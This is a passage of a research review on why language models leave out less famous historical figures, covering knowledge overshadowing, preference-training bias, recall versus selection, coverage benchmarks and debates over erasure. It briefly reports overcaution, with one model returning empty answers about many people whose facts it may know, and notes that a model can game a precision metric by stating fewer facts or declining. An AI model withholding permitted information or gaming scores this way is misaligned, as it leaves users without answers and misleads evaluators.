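### Famous names in place of the right ones

A model can also give a famous name that doesn't meet the conditions of the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied questions with two conditions, such as "female" and "AI scientist". They found that a model sometimes answers as if one condition were absent. If A is the condition that dominates and B is the other, then

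p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. When they asked the model OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li, but also the journalist Emine Saner and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of outstanding male AI scientists in the model's training data and none of outstanding female AI scientists.

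To test whether such imbalances cause the errors, Zhang and colleagues trained several models on invented facts, with one condition appearing 10 to 100 times as often as another. They asked about the rarer condition and measured how often the models gave the common one's answer. When the ratio increased from 10:1 to 100:1, Llama-2-7B's error rate on questions about when an event happened rose from 45.7% to 70.5%.

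Larger models generally made more of these errors. In a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the error rate rose steadily with the logarithm of both relative popularity and model size. But the increase with size was sometimes small. In the 2024 experiments, the average error rate on random sequences of tokens rose only from 77.3% to 82.1% between the smallest and largest Pythia models. All the models in those experiments are small by current standards.

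Overshadowing could explain why a model would list Susan B. Anthony as a signer. She fits "women's rights leader" so well that a model that gave too little weight to the particular document would be likely to name her. This false inclusion also leaves out an actual signer if the reader asked for only eight names or the model stops at eight.

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, found similar errors in questions with several conditions. When they asked GPT-4o for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, its answer included Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. They report that models favor famous subjects even when these are wrong, and often precede the answer with a warning that it may not fit, which at least gives readers a reason to check it.

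Hao and colleagues base this finding on reading examples and don't say how often it happens. They report that GPT-4o's answers to history questions met every condition 70% of the time when there were up to four conditions, and 43% of the time when there were more. For Llama 3 70B, the share rose from 52% to 63%, so extra conditions don't always make answers worse. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the study included no reasoning models.

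Larger counts only partly support the idea that wrong answers tend to be famous. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured a subject's popularity by how many languages had a Wikipedia page about it. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

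But a figure of around 50% would not be surprising if popularity had no effect. The share was much higher for birthplaces, where the answers are cities, than for films or songs. For films, the median wrong answer had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the median right answer, so when the model got a director wrong, it often gave a more obscure name. Ni and colleagues suggest that models rely most on popular answers in subjects where they have little knowledge, which fits the birthplace results.

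A better-controlled experiment did find a preference for popular subjects. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare pairs of rivers, cities, people and other subjects, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each number separately, such as each river's length, to see what the models knew. They then balanced the pairs so that the more popular subject was the right answer half the time, both when the model's own numbers gave the right answer and when they didn't.

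Models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the right answer was the more popular subject, but the order of the two names in the question had a larger effect. When the models reasoned step by step, they relied more on the numbers they knew. These results suggest that popularity can affect an answer even when a model has the relevant facts, but only modestly. The effect could be larger when a model has to come up with the names itself instead of choosing between two.

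### How training may favor typical answers

Training on human preferences could make famous names even more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers systematically favor familiar text. They call this typicality bias and report finding it in the data sets developers use for preference training. They consider it a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers although many others would be acceptable.

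According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a pretrained model already assigns a higher probability, even among equally correct answers. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because the additional raters share it.

This could widen the gap between famous and less famous historical names. Suppose a pretrained model is 20 times as likely to name Stanton next as Palmer, and both answers are correct. If preference training in effect raises these probabilities to the power of 1.5 and then rescales them, Stanton becomes about 89 times as likely as Palmer. The model has lost no facts, but it is now much less likely to name Palmer before it stops. These studies did not measure how preference training changes lists of historical actors, so the size of any real effect is unknown.

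Researchers also disagree about when answers become less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes the loss to preference training and finds that variety survives the stage before it, in which models learn from example answers. After preference training, 40% to 79% of questions in one test produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some model families lose the most variety at the earlier stage. It also finds that some models give answers that are too varied.

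Raters may not be the only cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites research by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Example answers about history that focus on a few famous people might similarly teach a model to name those people.

Answer keys written by models could have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues had a 14B model write keys for synonym questions, and the keys contained only 51% of the words in WordNet. They then rewarded a 3B model for answers in these keys. It gave a correct synonym, according to WordNet, 72.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a model rewarded using WordNet itself. The researchers had predicted that the model would also learn to avoid correct words missing from the keys, but it didn't, so the result only weakly supports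 the idea that incomplete keys would train a model to stop naming people like Palmer.

If all models favored the same typical answers, a reader couldn't find the missing names by asking a second model. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that much of this similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the original claim is right. Some agreement is desirable in answers about history, since any good answer about Seneca Falls should include Stanton.

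### Asking for a longer list

A model can sometimes describe a range of answers that it rarely gives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of the responses were the same option. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes using this ability by prompting a model for several answers and the probability of each.

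For questions with many right answers, a plain request to list them all may work just as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on a set of simple questions. With the plain request, GPT-4o's coverage was 48.2% when the researchers allowed up to ten answers, 89.8% with up to 50 and 92.8% with up to 100. With verbalized sampling, the figures were 46.6%, 84.3% and 87.2%.

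This is better evidence than the short word lists that stopping too soon matters, because the model could produce most of the right answers if it kept going. It also suggests a simple test for Seneca Falls: asking for 100 names instead of asking who signed. But these figures measure only coverage. A model pushed to name 100 signers might name Palmer, or it might complete the list with well-known suffragists who weren't there.

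## Tests that separate the three explanations

The three explanations can all be partly right, because each concerns a different step. A model names Rhoda Palmer only if it has stored the fact that she signed, can recall it, and chooses her before it stops. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the chance that it names her is the product of three probabilities:

P(named) = P(stored) × P(recallable if stored) × P(chosen if recallable)

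The table applies this to a famous person and an obscure one. Calderon and colleagues measured the stored and recallable figures for Gemini 3 Pro on popular and rare Wikipedia facts. The figures for being chosen are invented.

| Person | Stored | Recallable if stored | Chosen if recallable | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.995 | 0.846 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Obscure | 0.945 | 0.633 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
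| Obscure, if stored as often as the famous person | 0.995 | 0.633 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Obscure, if recalled as easily | 0.945 | 0.846 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Obscure, if chosen as often | 0.945 | 0.633 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

In this example, the model is 3.75 times as likely to name the famous person as the obscure one. Storage contributes a factor of 1.05, recall 1.34 and selection 2.67. Selection is the largest factor only because of the invented figures. If the model chose the obscure person 60% of the time instead of 30%, selection would contribute 1.33, about the same as recall.

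The measured figures may not apply to historical actors either. They come from questions with one right answer, so 0.633 may understate how hard it is to recall Palmer's name when a question has 100 right answers.

The tests also need a rule for telling failures of recall from failures of selection, since a name that never appears could count as either. A workable rule is that a name is recallable if the model produces it in answer to some question about the event that doesn't contain the name. The number of attempts still matters, because a model can fail 20 times in a row and still have up to a 14% chance of succeeding on each attempt (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, *Knowing Without Naming*, 2026).

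### What each explanation predicts

| Change | If the name is not stored | If it is stored but not recallable | If it is recallable but not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is larger | More correct names | Little change | Little change |
| The model thinks for longer | Little change | More correct names, especially obscure ones | More correct names, if the model uses its thinking to collect candidates |
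| The user asks for more names | Mostly wrong additions | Mostly wrong additions | Mostly correct additions |
| The user shows the model the missing name | The model can't tell it from an invented name | The model recognizes it | The model recognizes it |

No single test separates all three explanations, but a combination can. If a model recognizes Palmer's name but doesn't produce it even when asked for 100 signers, the likely problem is recall. An improvement from thinking is the hardest result to interpret because thinking could help with either recall or selection.

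Research on models' internal computation gives some support to the prediction about asking for more names. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examines how models answer questions with several right answers, such as listing the cities of a country. At each step, a model first raises the probability of all the answers it can recall and then lowers the probability of those it has already given. A model could therefore recall a less famous name from the start but not give it until it has listed the better-known ones.

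### What models produce when asked for everything

Giordano and Razniewski's benchmark, BeQu, asks models for all the facts they know about a subject. It provides evidence on model size, thinking and requests for more facts. They ran most of their tests on 500 subjects. A separate model judged whether each fact in the reference set followed from a model's answer, and it agreed with human judgments of coverage 75% of the time.

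None of the 20 models covered more than 35% of the reference facts, and Gemma 3 4B covered the least, at 5.6%. Larger models generally did better, as the training-data view predicts. Among the ten models with published sizes, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of size was 0.81. But Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, had a lower F1 than the much smaller Gemma 3 12B (0.119 compared with 0.203).

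Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, found a similar pattern with fixed lists, such as the 88 constellations that astronomers recognize. They asked 11 open models 1,183 questions whose correct answers were lists of 5 to 161 items, taken from textbooks, official documents and other reference works. F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, and rose from 0.17 to 0.27 between the smallest and largest Gemma models. But a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 0.33 while a Qwen model with 27 billion scored 0.12, so size explains only part of what models leave out. The benchmark does not separate famous items from obscure ones, so it can't show which items benefit most from size.

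Differences between successive versions of GPT are even harder to attribute to storage. In a smaller test on 200 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski found that F1 was 0.417 for GPT-5.1, 0.234 for GPT-5.2 and 0.443 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 covered only 13.5% of the reference facts, but its precision was 87.7%, the highest of the nine versions they tested. It more likely stated only its highest-confidence facts, since a model that had lost much of its stored knowledge would probably make more mistakes.

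The effect of thinking varied by model. Giordano and Razniewski ran three models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks.

| Model | Coverage at low effort | Coverage at medium effort | Coverage at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.2% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.5% | 26.2% | 24.5% |

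At low effort, Opus showed its thinking for only 60 of the 500 subjects, returned nothing for 90 and averaged 11 facts per subject. At high effort, it returned nothing for 15 and averaged 23 facts, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that extra effort mainly made Opus state more of the facts it could already recall. It may also have helped Opus recall more facts, but their results can't separate the two effects.

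Thinking has a clearer effect on questions with one answer. Gekhman and colleagues asked models the same questions up to 100 times with thinking on and off. For Qwen3-32B, thinking nearly doubled the share of difficult questions that it answered correctly at least once. These questions don't require a list, so stopping too soon can't explain the gain. The effect may be less clear in BeQu because a request for everything doesn't give the model anything specific to search for. Gekhman and colleagues also turned thinking off completely, while BeQu only reduced it.

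BeQu's standard prompt gives 50 to 100 facts as possible counts for a very popular subject and 5 or 10 for a less popular one. Giordano and Razniewski changed these numbers to see whether models would produce more facts if asked for more. GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 20.7% with the smallest numbers to 27.9% with 33 to 66 facts for popular subjects and 3 to 7 for others. Asking for still more didn't help. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 56 facts per subject instead of 38 when the numbers roughly tripled, but its coverage fell from 28.0% to 27.2% and its precision from 55.0% to 49.4%.

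Models stop too soon when a prompt asks for little, but longer answers eventually add facts that are wrong or missing from the reference set. GPT-4o gained far more from longer answers on the simple list questions in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. The gain probably depends on how many right answers a model can easily recall, which could be 15 or 90 for the signers at Seneca Falls.

### Popularity and the limits of the reference set

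To test the effect of popularity, Giordano and Razniewski grouped subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They sampled 200 subjects from each group.

| Statements in Wikidata | Share of subjects | GPT-5.4's coverage | DeepSeek V3.2's coverage | Llama 4 Scout's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 62% | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
| 20–49 | 33% | 0.285 | 0.277 | 0.059 |
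| 50 or more | 5% | 0.387 | 0.362 | 0.081 |

The share of facts that GPT-5.4 covered was 1.6 times as high for the most popular subjects as for the least popular. But the prompt included an instruction to expect fewer facts about less popular subjects, so part of the difference may come from the model following it. A fairer test would leave that instruction out.

The absolute figures are also uncertain because the reference set uses at most 20 web documents per subject. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 documents for 100 of the subjects, and the first 20 contained only 41% of the information in the larger collection. The remaining facts are probably less well known, so models' coverage of everything on the web is probably lower than BeQu's figures.

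Other flaws make the models look worse than they are. Giordano and Razniewski checked the reference facts the same way they checked the models' statements. About 91% of the Wikipedia facts passed, compared with 56% of the web facts, which make up most of the set. The gap is partly because some web facts were noisy or off topic. The judge could also be too strict. One model described a Portuguese railway's connections, operator and length but got no credit for the fact that it was a branch line.

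These problems affect comparisons between popular and obscure subjects more than comparisons between models, because every model is scored against the same reference set. Twenty documents may contain nearly everything online about an obscure person but only the best-known facts about a famous one, which would make the famous person's facts easier for a model to cover.

### Caution about people

All three models that Giordano and Razniewski compared did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, which suggests a fourth cause of omission. The model may refuse to give facts about a person even when it can recall them. The formula would then need another factor, the probability that the model does not refuse.

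BeQu counts every person equally, so if GPT-5.4's 32 empty lists for people scored zero, its 13.5% coverage of people amounts to about 20% for the 68 it did answer. That is close to its coverage of artifacts (20.0%) and locations (20.7%), though still far below events (39.6%). Unwillingness to answer could explain why people came last for this model. But GPT-5.4 probably knew less about the people it skipped, so 20% is probably higher than it would have scored if it had answered for everyone. It also returned some empty lists in other categories, and the same adjustment would raise its coverage there too.

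DeepSeek V3.2 probably lacks or confuses some facts about people. The reference texts supported only 35.3% of its statements about people, its lowest share in any category. They contradicted 15.2%, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.4, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. Caution alone wouldn't explain this result, because a model that was only being cautious would make few false statements.

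To test for caution, researchers could ask GPT-5.4 a simple multiple-choice question about each of the 32 people, such as where they were born. If it did much better than chance, it was probably withholding facts. If the caution comes from training to protect privacy, it should affect long-dead people less than living ones. But a model may not connect the name Sarah Smith with the woman who signed a declaration in 1848, so it may be as cautious about her as about a living person.

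### Showing a model the missing name

Xia and colleagues tested recognition with 2,406 definitions of English and Chinese words. They asked six models for each word 21 times, then gave each model four options for the words it had never produced. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time when the right word was "unilateralism". It chose "unilateralism" from the four options whatever their order, and produced it in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u".

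Among the failures with a clear result, words that models recognized outnumbered those they didn't by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. But a model can choose the right option just because it fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the wrong one 28% to 41% of the time.

Giving the model a first letter provided stronger evidence because it still had to produce the word. It succeeded on 11.2% of English words with a plain retry, 61.6% with the correct first letter, and 4.8% with a wrong one. The model may have retrieved a stored word, or it may have searched for any word that fitted both the letter and the definition. Either way, it had more of the needed knowledge than its first 21 answers showed.

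The result may not apply to historical names. Xia and colleagues excluded proper names, and the same kind of cue corrected only 2.0% of failures on 300 facts that weren't about words. They also asked models whether they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it. The models were about as likely to say yes for words they failed to recognize as for words they recognized, so asking can't replace testing.

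Li and Shi's results for people point more towards missing knowledge. Models recognized over 95% of Nobel, Turing and Fields prize winners when shown their names, and almost none of the invented people. Li and Shi also tested every medalist from China's 2009 National Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Models recognized 10% of gold medalists, 3% of silver and 2% of bronze. Few other tests cover a complete list of people from a single event, though most of these medalists are presumably still alive. Like Li and Shi's other tests, this one measured what other information models had about the people, not whether models could recall who was on the list.

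An extra cue didn't help either. For 11 people who had created software or other well-known work, Li and Shi added the name of the work to the prompt, and average recognition changed by −0.01. If the models had stored other facts about these people but failed to recall them, naming the work should have brought out some of those facts.

The closest evidence about historical actors comes from Guey and colleagues, who found that the same models named Alexander Popov far more often in Russian than in other languages. Missing knowledge can't explain most of this difference unless the models stored his claim in a form they can retrieve only when asked in Russian. Li and Shi found that switching from English to Chinese prompts changed no group's recognition rate by more than 4 percentage points. The two studies asked different models about different people, but together they suggest that language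 affects which names a model produces more than which names it recognizes.

When Guey and colleagues named a claimant in the question, some answers still left the name out. A failure to store or recall the name can't explain those omissions, but the model may have judged the rival's claim to be stronger. Among claimants less prominent in the historical record, those with more national commemoration appeared much more often (rank correlation 0.80).

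### How people do on similar tests

People also recognize names they fail to produce. *Hidden Figures in Software Engineering* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 students in 20 countries and asked them to name scientists from underrepresented groups, including women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, who had contributed to computing. About 43% couldn't name anyone. But when shown a list of seven such scientists, over 95% said they were familiar with at least one.

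The list mostly helped with famous names. Of the students surveyed, 88% recognized Alan Turing, 59% Ada Lovelace and 46% Grace Hopper. Only 4% recognized Clarence Ellis, the first African American to earn a doctorate in computer science. Similarly, 4% recognized Christopher Strachey and 3% Peter Landin, both pioneers of programming languages, and just one student recognized the game designer Danielle Bunten Berry. Most of the students had never learned these last four names or had forgotten them entirely.

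Some students also knew a name without connecting it to the question. They mentioned Turing 47 times when naming important scientists in the history of computing, but only 18 times when naming scientists from underrepresented groups. A model might similarly describe Palmer as a women's rights supporter without connecting her to Seneca Falls.

The survey relied on students' own reports of what they recognized. To catch careless answers, the researchers included two invented scientists, Amy Bing and Leonard Cooper, and excluded students who claimed to know them. People show less recognition on harder tests. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose from four options after failing to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question. They were right 33.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognize the answer,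 they recognized only about 12% of the answers they had failed to recall.

### An experiment with historical actors

None of these studies measured storage, recall and selection for the same people. An experiment that did so could start with complete lists of participants, such as the 100 signers, ships' crews and petitioners. It would need more than one event, because a share near 50% measured on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 people. OLMo would be a good model to test because researchers can count how often each person is mentioned together with the event in its training data.

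For each person, the researchers would run four tests:

1. To test storage, they would give the model passages from several sources up to the person's name and see whether it supplies the name. They would repeat this with the names of neighbors who did not take part, to measure how often the model can guess.
2. To test recall, they would ask questions that lead from the event to the person without giving the name. For Charlotte Woodward, they could use the question about the 1920 amendment. Where the records offer no such detail, they could give the first few letters of the name and compare the result with a plain retry and with the wrong letters.
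3. To test recognition, they would mix participants with real neighbors and invented people and ask the model who took part.
4. To test selection, they would ask the ordinary question many times, count how often each name appears, and then ask for as many names as the full list contains.

The first, second and fourth tests measure the three factors for famous and obscure people. The product of these factors should match how often the model names each group. If the model names people more often than that, it is probably guessing. If it often refuses to answer, the formula needs the extra factor for caution. The recognition test checks the others, because a model that has stored a name should be able to distinguish it from an invented one.

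Each factor's share of the gap can depend on the order in which the factors are made equal. In the worked example, giving the obscure person the famous person's chance of being chosen adds 0.30 to the chance of being named if that change comes first, but 0.42 if the other two factors have already been made equal. Using logarithms avoids this problem because they turn the product of the factors into a sum. The shares in the example are then 4% for storage, 22% for recall and 74% for selection. The example uses invented numbers, and real measurements could give very different shares.

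The researchers could then repeat the tests with a larger model from the same family, with thinking turned on, and in a second language. If the model named more signers with thinking on, the results would show whether thinking helped it recall names it couldn't recall before or just led it to list more of the names it already could.

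## When leaving someone out is a fault

Why a model leaves out Rhoda Palmer is a separate question from whether it should have named her. Most people who ask about Seneca Falls want to know what happened and who mattered, but the people who seem to matter may just be the ones earlier writers chose to mention.

### The case for selection

No historian includes everyone. In *What Is History?*, the British historian E. H. Carr argued that historians can take in only a tiny fraction of the facts about even their own specialty. Millions of people have crossed the Rubicon, a small river in Italy, but only Caesar's crossing interests historians.

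Carr considers a fact significant, and so worth keeping, if it fits into an explanation of events. In his example, Jones has been drinking and drives a car with defective brakes round a blind corner, killing Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked, but an inquiry would look at the drink, the brakes and the corner, because dealing with those could prevent other deaths. By this standard, a short account of Seneca Falls can leave out Palmer if her signature doesn't help explain why the convention happened or what came of it. The Reviews in History review *What is History?* describes Carr's message as misconceived, but accepts that his central ideas are arguably the mainstream view in British historical practice.

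Selection also serves the reader, since someone who asks for the main figures has asked the model to leave people out. Even historians who want to restore forgotten people accept limits. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Rossiter (1993) asks whether all scientists, all botanists or only Wellesley College's graduates should remember a woman who taught botany there for forty years. She concedes that "not everyone can or should be remembered by everyone else," but objects that similar achievements don't receive similar recognition.

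### Why fame is a poor guide to importance

Carr selects by significance, while a model that favors famous names selects by fame. The results would be much the same if people became famous in proportion to what they did. But in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones get too little. He took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more.

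Showing this requires comparing contributions of about equal merit. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton therefore looks at collaborators and at scientists who made the same discovery independently. He quotes the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who wrote two papers together, published them back to back and took turns as first author. Lewontin was better known in the field, and the paper he led received about 525 citations, compared with about 310 for the one Hubby led. Fame may not explain the whole gap, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results.

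Merton also cites Stephen Cole, who studied American physicists and found that papers by well-known authors gained recognition somewhat faster than papers of similar quality by others. Cole judged quality by later citations, so if fame also raised citation counts, the comparison understates the effect.

Merton's 1968 paper itself gave Harriet Zuckerman too little credit. He later acknowledged that she should have been a co-author because the paper drew so heavily on her interviews with Nobel laureates.

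The statistician Stephen Stigler made a related point in 1980 with an ironic law, "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." According to LITFL's *Stigler’s Law of Eponymy*, he credited the idea to Merton so that the law would apply to itself. Hubble's law in astronomy fits, because Georges Lemaître derived it two years before Edwin Hubble. There are exceptions, such as Student's t distribution, which carries the pseudonym of William Gosset, who did discover it. Stigler's law is still a useful warning that the name attached to a discovery is weak evidence of who made it.

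Rossiter argues that women in science are especially likely to lose credit. She calls this the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage, who described it in the nineteenth century. Rossiter counted 9 women among the 426 living scientists in *Modern Men of Science* in 1966, and 2 among 420 in its 1968 volume. She found 25 women in the roughly 2,000 entries of the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*.

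These counts alone don't show that anyone left out deserving women, because there were few women to include. In a study of American graduates from 1924 to 1934, women made up 2% of the science PhDs listed in a standard directory, about the same share as in the 1966 volume. Rossiter's paired cases are stronger evidence. In 1905, Nettie Stevens and Edwin B. Wilson each discovered that chromosomes determine sex, but textbooks and the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* credited Wilson.

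A model trained on those textbooks will tend to name Wilson too. Its answer would match its sources but still be unfair to Stevens.

### Silences in the sources

Carr saw that historians work from records that other people have already selected. He pointed out that our picture of Greece in the fifth century BC comes mostly from a small group of Athenian citizens, and that we know little about how it looked to a Spartan, a Persian or a slave.

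Omissions can mislead readers without anyone being dishonest. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, left 300 boxes of papers when he died in 1929. His secretary published three volumes of selections, which favored his successes with the Western powers. They gave less space to his dealings with the Soviet Union, which had taken up much of his attention but achieved little. A reader of those volumes would misjudge how Stresemann spent his time.

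The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences can enter history at four stages: when people create sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to write narratives, and decide in retrospect what was significant.

All four stages affected the record of Seneca Falls. People who attended without signing left little trace in the sources, and no archive is known to hold the original declaration. The *History of Woman Suffrage* left out many Black activists. It also helped make the convention a landmark, which gave the people there a significance that campaigners elsewhere lacked.

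An answer isn't at fault for omitting someone whose name no source preserves. Omissions that arise in the two later stages are different, because a model's training text may contain local histories and family papers as well as the standard accounts. An answer that draws only on the standard accounts repeats an omission that the model could have corrected.

### A definition of erasure

Critics often call such omissions erasure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a six-part definition that sets out what someone must specify to support that charge against a language system. Suppose a user asks a model who discovered that chromosomes determine sex, and it answers, "Edwin B. Wilson, in 1905."

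| Part | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the system may have erased | Nettie Stevens |
| Object of analysis | Where the erasure may appear | The model's answer |
| Base knowledge | The information that the answer should reflect | The published record of both discoveries |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that the answer should not repeat | Men receiving the credit for women's discoveries |
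| Alternative | A possible answer that reflects the same knowledge and repeats the pattern less | "Nettie Stevens and Edwin B. Wilson, independently, in 1905" |
| De-emphasis | How the answer gives the target less prominence than the alternative does | It leaves out her name |

An answer can therefore name someone and still understate her work. For example, an answer that described the physicist Lise Meitner as Otto Hahn's assistant would play down her part in discovering nuclear fission, even though a count of names would include her.

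An omission is not always erasure. Liu and colleagues examined a summary of a news story about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed foreign tourists. The summary left out everyone's nationality. Liu and colleagues did not call this erasure because they could not identify a harmful pattern that it repeated.

The background conditions are the most contestable part. They don't have to involve a social group. Liu and colleagues give the example of an automatic meeting summary that leaves out an employee whose contributions coworkers have routinely overlooked. By the same reasoning, someone could argue that the routine neglect of obscure people is a harmful pattern, so that leaving out almost any little-known signer could count as erasure. A defender of selection would reply that neglecting people who did little to shape events is not an injustice, and the definition makes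 this disagreement explicit but can't resolve it.

### Omissions that recur across answers

Leaving someone out of one short answer may be reasonable, even if making the same kind of omission in a thousand answers is not. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns across many answers. They studied places rather than historical figures, and used Google's PaLM and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old.

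In one experiment, researchers asked PaLM 2 which city to visit for an interest such as art, museums or history. The 280 answers included no cities from eight of the world's 22 regions, among them the Caribbean and Western, Central and Eastern Africa. Southern Europe appeared in 48.9% of answers. London was the only Northern European city mentioned, and Paris accounted for 94% of the mentions of Western European cities.

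Each question asked for one city, so an answer recommending only Rome would have left out nothing the user requested. The complete absence of eight regions is harder to defend, especially when the interests included "cultural experiences" and "authentic places". But Qadri and colleagues don't say how often each region should have appeared. Equal shares would make little sense, because some regions have far more museums than others.

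The other experiment measured what Qadri and colleagues call simplification, which means reducing a culture to one aspect. PaLM wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were Western, while nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least were in Africa or Asia. For economic themes, seven of the top ten were in Africa or Asia. Even so, descriptions of African cities mentioned culture slightly more often (21.4%) than the economy (20.0%). The raters were crowd workers recruited in India, who may have known little about many of the cities.

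Liu and colleagues credit this research with describing in detail the background conditions, the Western habit of presenting richer countries as centers of culture and poorer ones as places to develop. But they had to infer the better alternative, which they suggest might be equal amounts of cultural information about each group of countries. A complaint about historical actors would be weaker for the same reason if it did not say whom better answers would include.

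### Leaders and everyone known to have taken part

Defenders and critics of selection disagree more about some questions than others. For example, one user might ask a model for the leaders of the Seneca Falls convention, while another might ask for everyone known to have taken part.

Apart from its mistake about Anthony, the invented eight-name answer would do well on the first request. It names all five planners, so its coverage is 100% if "leaders" means the planners. For the second request, it leaves out at least 93 people. Carr's argument doesn't justify those omissions, because this user didn't ask for a selection. The real disagreement is about questions like "Who was at Seneca Falls?", which could be either kind of request.

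For the leaders, a good test is whether adding the omitted person would change the explanation of the event. Meitner easily passes this test because, according to Rossiter, she realized in 1939 that what she and Hahn had done, but could not explain, was nuclear fission. Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize, but an account that names only him leaves out the person who understood the result.

Stevens is a harder case. Because Wilson made the same discovery, either scientist's work can explain how biologists learned what determines sex. Carr's standard therefore can't justify choosing Wilson over Stevens. Rossiter's principle that similar achievements deserve similar recognition would require naming both.

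Any one signer at Seneca Falls may not change the explanation much, but as a group the signers show that the declaration had support beyond its organizers, including from 32 men. An answer about the leaders can convey this without naming every signer. The second user asked for the signers' names, so that answer should include Palmer whether or not her name helps explain the event.

Repeatedly leaving out the same person matters most when several people have equal claims to be named. Suppose six people led an event equally and each answer has room for three. If a model chose at random, a particular leader would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being missing from ten answers in a row. If one leader never appeared, lack of space would be a poor excuse. But if three leaders were more important, naming the same three every time would be good history. If a user asks for everyone, even one incomplete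 answer falls short, and if the same names are missing each time, the user can't recover them by asking again.

Telling the reader about the omission also helps the first user more than the second. An answer that names the five planners and adds that 100 people signed the declaration gives the first user a fair picture in a few extra words. The second user would still lack most of the names but would know to look for a full list. A general warning, such as "and others" after Wilson's name, would tell the reader that someone was missing, but Wilson would still get the only named credit for a discovery that Stevens also made.

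## How to measure what an answer leaves out

An answer that names only Elizabeth Cady Stanton as a signer contains no false names, so a test that looks only for errors would give it full marks. One widely used test of long answers works this way. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked these against Wikipedia. The score for a biography is

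FActScore = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts in the biography

ChatGPT's precision averaged 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. The averages exclude people a system declined to write about.

Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts or declining more often. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score. In a further test using biographies of 500 people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

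An answer can lose marks for stating that information is scarce. PerplexityAI wrote that little information was available about Zamfir Arbore, who had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, and the annotators marked the statement as unsupported.

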